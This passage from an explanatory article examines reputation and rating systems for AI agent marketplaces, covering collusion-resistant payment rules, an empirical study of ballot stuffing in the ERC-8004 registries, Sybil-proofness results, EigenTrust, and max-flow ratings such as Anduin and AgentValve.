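But the witnesses can do better by agreeing to report "good" whatever happens. The forecast then gives "good" a probability of 0.71, and each witness earns 91 cents. A lone witness who broke the agreement and reported "bad" would get only 63 cents. Miller and colleagues prove that a witness does best by reporting honestly when the others do, but under their rule honesty isn't the only stable arrangement, and in this example it isn't the most profitable one.

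Bribes can corrupt even a witness that acts alone. A false "good" costs the witness about 7 cents on average, so a supplier can buy one for 10 cents. To outweigh a $10 bribe, the central body would have to multiply every payment by about 145, to an average of roughly $90 a report. Miller and colleagues show how witnesses can fund one another's payments so that the central body's budget balances, but a witness may then lose money in a particular case and need to post a bond. They also note that sellers are harder to rate than products. If a seller varies its service, one customer's experience is a weaker guide to the next customer's, and the forecasts that the payments depend on become unreliable.

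In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2009), Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings consider colluding groups of some or all of the witnesses, and ask in each case whether any payment rule resists the group. Where one does, they use an optimisation program to find an efficient rule. An important part of their approach is to compare a report with several others instead of one, so that the rule can avoid rewarding unanimous reports.

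A simple rule of this kind works for the same product with four witnesses. A witness that reports "good" gets $3 if exactly two of the other three also report "good". A witness that reports "bad" gets $4 if exactly one of the other three reports "good". All other reports earn nothing. Honest witnesses earn $1.11 each on average, and a witness does better by telling the truth whether its experience was good or bad. If all four always report "good", or all four always report "bad", they earn nothing.

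A better-organised group can still beat this rule. Suppose three members always report "bad" and the fourth always reports "good". Each of the three then collects $4, and if they share the money equally, all four get $3. The rule works against a group that can only agree on a common answer, but not against one that can assign roles and share the money, which a single owner of all four witnesses can easily do.

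### A public registry of ratings for AI agents

ERC-8004, the set of public registries for AI agents, lets anybody act as a witness. The first draft of the standard, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), proposed instead that an agent accepting a task should authorise the client to leave feedback on it. This would have kept strangers from bad-mouthing the agent, but it would not have stopped ballot stuffing, because an agent could have authorised its own accomplices. An agent could also have refused to authorise a customer it expected to complain.

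The registries that went live in early 2026 have no such step. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* describes their design. Each agent has an entry in an identity registry. In a second registry, any blockchain address can rate an agent, except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators. A rating is a number with two optional labels and an optional link to a file of evidence. The reviewer can withdraw a rating, but the record stays public. The design also includes a registry for independent checks of agents' work, but nobody had deployed it on the main networks by the time of the study.

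The rule against rating one's own agent applies to addresses, so an owner can get around it by rating the agent from a new wallet. Rating values also have almost no limits. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to 0.

The study collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the registries' launch in late January and early February to May 13, 2026, along with the linked files, fees and x402 payments. Most registered agents were placeholders. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had not linked any file describing themselves, so it is unclear what their reviewers were rating.

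For evidence of real transactions, the researchers searched the files attached to ratings for proof of payment or a reference to a task. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of the ratings had neither. A reviewer might have paid without attaching proof, so on Base the researchers also checked whether each reviewer had ever sent anyone a payment of the type x402 uses. Only 6.2% of reviewers had, and they gave 5.1% of the ratings.

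### How the study links reviewers

A new wallet can't pay blockchain fees until somebody sends it some of the chain's currency. The researchers identified the first address to fund each reviewer's wallet and traced the funding back. If A first funded B and B first funded C, B and C belong to the same group. The researchers also joined groups across blockchains when the same address had funded reviewers on more than one blockchain. They ignored funding from smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain, because one contract may send money to many unrelated users. Then they recomputed every agent's score without the reviewers that shared a funder.

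| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a transaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers linked by funding | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from linked reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with a rating from a linked reviewer | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings without them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
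| Median fee for one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Ethereum differs from the other two. Nearly three quarters of its reviewers were linked, but they left fewer than half the ratings, and most rated agents still had some feedback after those ratings were removed. On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 linked reviewers produced almost all of the ratings.

Some groups of reviewers behaved as if one party ran each group. On BNB Smart Chain, one address had funded 20 reviewers that left 21,863 ratings on 312 agents, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with a common funder rated three agents 90 times, and 89% of the ratings were 100. The most regular case was on Base, where one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a rating of 100. Of those wallets, 79 made no further transactions.

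Removing the linked reviewers affected the scores of the remaining rated agents differently on the three chains. On Ethereum, the median agent's displayed score was 11 points higher with the linked reviewers than without them, and 15.9 points higher among agents that offered a service. This fits ballot stuffing aimed at the agents that buyers were most likely to consider. On Base the median difference was close to zero, and on BNB Smart Chain the linked reviewers had lowered scores by 9.1 points. Thousands of identical ratings of 70 there look more like the work of an automated script than bad-mouthing. These differences are rough because ratings with different labels use different scales.

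Proof of payment did not distinguish good ratings from bad. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings with a declared payment came from linked reviewers, the same share as among ratings without any evidence. The registry doesn't check the proofs, so a reviewer can enter anything.

### Leaving the filtering to the reader

A later draft of the standard, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, warns that Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, can still inflate the reputation of fake agents. It says the protocol's contribution is to make the signals public in a common format, and expects others to build systems that rate the reviewers. In the deployed version, anyone who asks for an agent's average score must list the reviewers whose ratings should count. The study's figures for the whole pool therefore describe a use that the standard advises against.

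But the reader needs some basis for choosing reviewers, and the study found that the systems meant to rate them did not exist yet. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate analysis of the registry, found that ordinary wallets left most of the feedback and that agents rarely rated one another. Most reviewers therefore have no ratings of their own. A requester in a referral network could instead ask the registry only for ratings from witnesses that its neighbours vouch for. But the registry has 76 reviewers on one chain and 618 on another, so the requester would seldom find any of those witnesses there.

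*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends changes to the standard itself:

- Each label should have a fixed unit and range, and the contract should reject values outside it.
- The summary should use a median or a trimmed mean and cap each reviewer's contribution. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
- Each rating should refer to a settled payment or a confirmed task. If that is impractical at first, the summary should count ratings with and without evidence separately.
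- Influence should cost more as it grows, for example through a deposit that the reviewer loses if a dispute goes against it.
- The standard should supply a default filter that groups reviewers by funding or by verified identity, limits each group's influence, and bars an owner's whole funding group from rating the owner's agents.

A median protects a score only while most ratings are honest, so alone it would change little on BNB Smart Chain or Base, where linked reviewers left more than 90% of ratings. Requiring a real payment would stop invented proofs. But an owner who pays their own agent from another wallet gets the money back and loses only the fees, so the limits on groups are also needed. The deposit would make lying more expensive, but honest customers would have to pay it too, for ratings that mostly benefit other people.

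### What a shared funder can prove

Shared funding is only indirect evidence of collusion. A cryptocurrency exchange may send withdrawals to thousands of unrelated customers from one address, so their new wallets would all have the same first funder. The study removed smart contracts from its list of funders but describes no similar step for exchanges, so some of its linked reviewers may be strangers who used the same exchange. A company could also fund many wallets for a legitimate purpose, such as checking every hour whether agents respond. Ratings from these wallets would not be independent, but they might be accurate.

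The method can miss collusion too. If an owner funds each wallet from a different source, the wallets have no common funder to find. Because the method excludes smart contracts, it also misses groups like the 80 wallets on Base, which received their money through a contract. The researchers connected those wallets to one operator only by examining the funding transactions individually, in a separate part of the study.

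For these reasons, "linked" is a safer word than "fake". The study's summary attributes "coordinated Sybil behavior" to the linked reviewers, but its methods description calls the groups candidates for coordinated campaigns. *AgentValve* uses the more careful wording when it cites the figures. The finding about evidence does not depend on the funding method. Even if every linked reviewer were an independent customer, almost none of the ratings would include any sign that a transaction took place.

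The study also leaves open whether anybody lost money by relying on these scores. On Base, the median agent with traceable x402 income had received $0.70, and the average was $16.74. The $0.0027 fee to change such an agent's score is 1/259 of the median income, so manipulation is cheap even at this scale. The sums at risk were still small in May 2026, and many of the ratings may have been made to prepare for buyers who had not yet arrived.

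## Limiting what invented witnesses can contribute

Researchers exposed the 80 wallets on Base by tracing their money back to one operator. An operator that hides its funding better can keep posing as 80 customers, or 80,000. These invented customers are Sybil identities, which one party runs as if they were separate agents. At the median fee on Base, a thousand ratings cost less than $3. If each rating reports one good order, plain pooling gives the supplier an estimate of 0.999. TRAVOS discounts reports from unknown witnesses, counting each of these as only about (0.18, 0.04), but a thousand of them still produce an estimate of 0.84.

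When one party can create as many names as it likes, the number of witnesses is not evidence. The requester therefore needs to limit the total contribution of that party's witnesses, however many there are.

### Copying the whole market

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that a score cannot limit what invented witnesses can contribute if it depends only on the pattern of praise among agents and not on who is asking. The only exception is a score that gives every agent the same value, which is useless. Tang (2008), in *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems*, sketches the proof, in which the attacker makes a copy of the market.

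Suppose a market has five agents. The furniture maker's agent R has praised the kitchen fitter K. K and the joiner J have both praised the supplier T, which has the highest score. The fifth agent, X, has praised J, and nobody has praised X.

X now invents four agents, R′, K′, J′ and T′, and has them repeat the pattern.

| Real praise | Invented praise |
|---|---|
| R → K | R′ → K′ |
| K → T | K′ → T′ |
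| J → T | J′ → T′ |
| X → J | X → J′ |

X can do this without anyone's consent, because it controls the identity at the start of every link in the second column. The market now has two halves of the same shape, joined at X. Any score that depends only on the shape must give T′ the same value as T. X used to rank below T, and it now runs a supplier that ties with T for first place. If X makes nine copies, a buyer that picks at random among the ten top suppliers has a 90% chance of picking one of X's.

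The choice of formula makes no difference, so a median or a majority filter fails in the same way as a plain average. Limiting how many names an attacker can add would not be enough either, because the theorem holds even if the attacker can add only one, as Loiseau (2016) notes in *Network Economics*.

R can still tell the halves apart by starting from its own position, because it has dealt with K but never with anyone in the invented half. Cheng and Friedman also showed that some scores computed from the requester's position resist Sybil identities.

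### Agents that everyone trusts in advance

Another way to tell the halves apart is to name a few trustworthy agents at the start. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina) does this for file-sharing networks, where dishonest members hand out fake files. Each member, or peer, scores every other peer by subtracting the number of bad downloads it got from that peer from the number of good ones, and replaces negative scores with zero. It then divides each score by the total so that its scores add up to 1. This stops a peer from gaining influence by exaggerating its praise.

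A peer's score is the sum of the others' opinions of it, each weighted by the score of the peer that holds the opinion. In every round of the calculation, a fraction a of all trust also goes straight to the pre-trusted peers, who might be the network's designers:

tⱼ = (1 − a)(c₁ⱼt₁ + … + cₙⱼtₙ) + a·pⱼ

Here tⱼ is the score of peer j, cᵢⱼ is peer i's opinion of j, and pⱼ is j's share of the pre-trusted allowance, which is zero for ordinary peers. A peer with no contacts of its own uses the pre-trusted peers instead.

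Suppose a group of liars praise only one another, and honest peers place a share e of their trust in the group because it serves some genuine files. The group's combined score M then satisfies M = (1 − a)(e(1 − M) + M), which gives

M = (1 − a)e / (a + (1 − a)e).

The formula does not depend on the number of liars, so inventing more of them does not increase the group's share of trust. But the group's members keep passing the trust they receive among themselves. With a = 0.1, if honest peers place 5% of their trust in the group, it ends up with 31% of all trust. Raising a to 0.5 holds the group to about 5%, but then half of all trust goes to the pre-trusted peers in every round, and ordinary experience counts for less.

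Cheng and Friedman's proof does not apply here because X cannot copy the pre-trusted peers' special status. The method's weak point is the choice of those peers. If one of four pre-trusted peers belongs to the group in the example, the group's share rises from 31% to 48%. Kamvar and colleagues call these peers essential and warn that none may belong to a malicious group. In their simulations, the method greatly reduced fake downloads even when 70% of peers worked together against it.

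EigenTrust still gives every buyer the same score for a given agent, so a buyer has to accept the designers' choice of whom to trust. In *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, Traupman considers full personalisation, in which each requester starts from its own contacts, necessary for resisting Sybil identities.

### Maximum flow as a limit

One personal score treats the market as a network of pipes, where each pipe's capacity is the value of the good trade recorded between two agents. The target's score is the maximum flow, the most that could run from the requester to the target without exceeding any pipe's capacity.

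Suppose R has done $10 of good trade with A and $5 with B. A has done $6 with the supplier, and B has done $9. The route through A can carry $6, because A's trade with the supplier limits it. The route through B can carry $5, because R's trade with B limits it. The supplier's score is the sum of the two, 11.

Suppose B once bought something worth $2 from X, and X invents a thousand customers that each record $1,000 of trade with X's new supplier, T′. All support for T′ has to pass through the $2 link from B to X, so the score of T′ cannot exceed 2, however much trade X invents beyond that link. A set of links that separates the requester from the target is called a *cut*, and the maximum flow always equals the capacity of the cut with the smallest capacity.

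This prevents an invented identity from scoring higher than its inventor could have scored alone. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, say it also protects rankings, while Loiseau says it does not. An example supports Loiseau, at least if an attacker may move its recommendations from one name to another. Suppose R has traded $10 with X and $4 with an honest supplier V, and X has traded $8 with V. V scores 12 and X scores 10. If X moves its recommendation of V to a second name that R has no links to, V's score drops to 4 and X ranks above V.

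A score based only on the shortest path from R avoids this problem, because X can't be on the shortest path to an agent that is nearer to R than X is. Loiseau lists one such score, PathRank, as resistant on both counts. But additional independent witnesses don't change a score that uses only one path.

### Payments as testimony

Anduin, a rating system by Ramji and colleagues, applies maximum flow to the public x402 payment records. It builds on Bazaar, a 2011 design for online marketplaces that tested whether the flow between a buyer and a seller was large enough to cover a proposed sale. Anduin has to rank hundreds of possible providers instead of approving one.

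The method uses payment records instead of querying witnesses. Suppose a buyer R has paid a provider P. Every other buyer that has paid P is a *co-user*, and its payments to other providers serve as testimony for them. Each route from R to the target T has three links: R's payments to P, the co-user's payments to P, and the co-user's payments to T. The capacity of a link is the amount paid, which the main test counts over the last 90 days.

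Ramji and colleagues compute three ratings for T in an example where R has paid P $4. One co-user has paid $8 to P and $8 to T, and another has paid $1 to each.

- The *flow* rating is 4. Both co-users have to share R's $4 link, so no more than $4 can get through.
- The *sum* rating is 5. Each co-user gets its own copy of R's link. The larger one carries $4 and the smaller one $1.
- The *amplified* rating is 8. The two copies of R's link form a common pool of $8, and the larger co-user can use whatever the smaller one leaves.

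The flow rating is the strictest of the three but often can't rank the candidates, because a target's rating stops rising once it equals everything R has spent. A well-supported provider and a very well-supported one may therefore get the same rating. In the test, 78% of buyers had such ties. The other two ratings give more weight to additional co-users, which is appropriate when those witnesses are independent.

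### Why an attacker gets no more support than it pays for

Suppose X wants to raise the rating of its own provider, T. Ramji and colleagues assume that no honest buyer has paid T and that X does not control any provider that R has used. Every route from R to T must therefore pass through a buyer wallet that X owns.

Each of those wallets became a co-user by paying one of R's providers, and it can carry no more support than it paid there. If X's wallets paid R's providers $100 in all, at most $100 of support can reach T, and that $100 went to somebody else. X can also move millions between its wallets and T for just the fees, but those transfers only raise the capacity of the link from the wallets to T. The support is still limited by what the wallets paid R's providers.

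The argument holds for all three ratings. The sum rating treats each wallet separately, but each one contributes at most what it paid, so the total is at most $100. The amplified rating enlarges only R's own links to its providers, so the wallets' links don't change.

Extra identities can still help X reach the limit. If R has paid P $4 and X pays P $100 from one wallet, T's sum rating is 4, because R's $4 link to P is the smallest on the path. If X splits the $100 across 25 wallets that pay $4 each, the rating is 100. A thousand wallets paying ten cents each would give the same rating, and no arrangement would give more. Under the flow rating, T never scores above 4, however much X spends.

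Simpler ratings have no such limit. If a rating counts the buyers that have paid T, X can raise it by paying T from many of its own wallets. If it counts co-users, each wallet needs one tiny payment to P and one to T. If it adds up what co-users have spent at T, a single wallet can pay P a cent and T a large sum, which X keeps.

### The test on 813 buyers

Ramji and colleagues also tested whether the ratings pick useful providers, using the same 813 returning buyers on which they had tested longer payment histories. They checked how often each rating, given 90 days of payments, put a buyer's next new provider first. They then calculated the minimum an attacker would have to spend to put its own provider first on all 813 buyers' lists, at a fee of 1.7 cents per payment.

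| Rating | Buyer's next provider ranked first | Cost of first place for all 813 buyers | Cost of a place in the top 25 for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Co-users' spending at the target | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of co-users | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

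The amplified rating was about as accurate as counting co-users, with a difference of 0.4 percentage points, or only three or four buyers, but it cost 23 times as much to manipulate. Both did well compared with a random guess, which would have been right about once in 400 tries, given an average of 381 candidates per buyer.

Counting all buyers looks safest in the third column only because one provider had a very large number of customers. An attacker could still reach the top five for $7,350 and the top ten for $848, and the rating predicted little.

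Ramji and colleagues also report 23.6% for the amplified rating, using a version based on the logarithm of spending. The $8,259 figure is for the version that adds fees to the amounts paid, which scored 22.8%. Counting payments instead of dollars also improved accuracy slightly, but an attacker can make many tiny payments for little more than the fees. Counting the separate days on which a buyer paid gave the best result, 25.5%. An attacker would have to wait to build up such a record, and Ramji and colleagues did not estimate what the waiting would cost.

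The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent, but buyers differed widely. The largest had spent $12,612, and an attacker could take first place on its list for $291, about what that buyer spent in two days. Under co-user counts, the attack cost $1.86. The 734 smallest buyers had spent about $5 each. They have very little protection under the flow rating, because an attacker never needs to spend more than the requester has spent to tie for first place.

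One payment can also influence many requesters, because it makes the paying wallet a co-user with everyone who uses the same provider. That is why reaching all 813 buyers cost only about $10 per buyer.

### What payments leave out

Because x402 buyers pay first, a customer that paid $8 for a useless answer supports the provider as strongly as a satisfied one. Ramji and colleagues' proof excludes this case by assuming that any honest buyer's payment is a sign of genuine service. But a fraudulent provider with real victims would collect both their money and their support. The accuracy test would not reveal the problem, because it measures where buyers went next, not whether they were satisfied with the service they got there.

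The attack may also cost X less than the calculation assumes, because X gets something in return for the $100 it pays R's providers. If X runs a business that already buys language-model calls and search results from popular providers, its ordinary purchases make it a co-user of many requesters at no extra cost.

The guarantee also depends on R's known providers being honest. Suppose R has paid $4 to a provider that X secretly owns. X can invent a co-user that pays that provider $4 and pays T another $4, and X gets both sums back, less about 3.4 cents in fees. Each invented co-user adds 4 to the sum and amplified ratings, so a hundred of them produce a rating of 400 for $3.40 in fees. The flow rating stops at 4. The sum and amplified ratings, which rank providers best, therefore fail badly if X first sells R something useful, while the stricter flow rating fails only slightly.

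A requester that has never paid anyone has no known providers, so it gets no ratings. A single payment is enough to start, but Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers first use a list of vetted providers. A new provider also has no rating until a co-user pays it. When several agents share a wallet, their histories are mixed, so a buyer of weather data may receive recommendations meant for a buyer of legal searches.

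### Limiting the loss instead of the score

Maximum flow limits the score of each invented identity but not the total for all of them, as Stannat and colleagues point out. In the earlier example, X's new supplier could score at most 2. But X can open a hundred suppliers behind the same link, and each can score 2. A requester that risks $2 on each of them can lose $200.

*AgentValve* describes a payment system that closes this gap by making each payment take up capacity on the links it relies on. A link's capacity is the amount that one agent's trust in another can support. A payment goes through only if the free capacity along routes from the buyer to the seller covers it. A program on the blockchain then reserves the capacity used until the buyer gives feedback. Good or neutral feedback frees the capacity, and bad feedback destroys it permanently. If R pays $2 to one of X's suppliers, the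 link to X is full, and a payment to the next supplier fails.

In the paper's illustration, two links, each with a capacity of 10, connect honest agents A and C to the region that an attacker B controls. B has invented four more agents and given the links among them capacities of 1,000, but honest buyers can still have at most 20 at risk. This limit covers all honest agents together, whereas Anduin calculates a separate rating for each requester.

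A dishonest buyer could also attack the system by routing payments through honest agents to its own seller and complaining every time, which would destroy capacity that honest agents need. Two rules limit the damage. First, the attacker gains capacity into the honest part of the network only by paying honest sellers and giving them good feedback, and each complaint uses up some of that capacity too. Second, no route may have more than a fixed number of links, H. For each dollar it has paid honest sellers, the attacker can therefore destroy at most H − 1 dollars of capacity between honest agents. With H = 4, an attacker that has paid them $10 can destroy at most $30.

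The limit holds only if the buyers' feedback is accurate. A buyer that can't recognise a bad market analysis will report success, which frees the capacity for the next bad analysis. Positive feedback on paid work also adds capacity, so the limit on the loss grows with the seller's reputation.

The network also needs honest agents to start from, much like EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers. A new seller pays an entry fee for a link from one of these agents, and a new buyer can make its first payment through one of them. Anduin offers newcomers no such help, but it does not require everyone to trust the same starting agents.

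The developers tested a prototype on a network built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, with up to 10,000 invented identities. The money at risk stayed within the proven limit. Approving a typical payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21. The median x402 payment in Ramji and colleagues' data was one cent, so approval would cost 4 to 21 times the purchase price. For an order of several hundred dollars the fee is negligible, but the requester needs that much free capacity leading to the seller.
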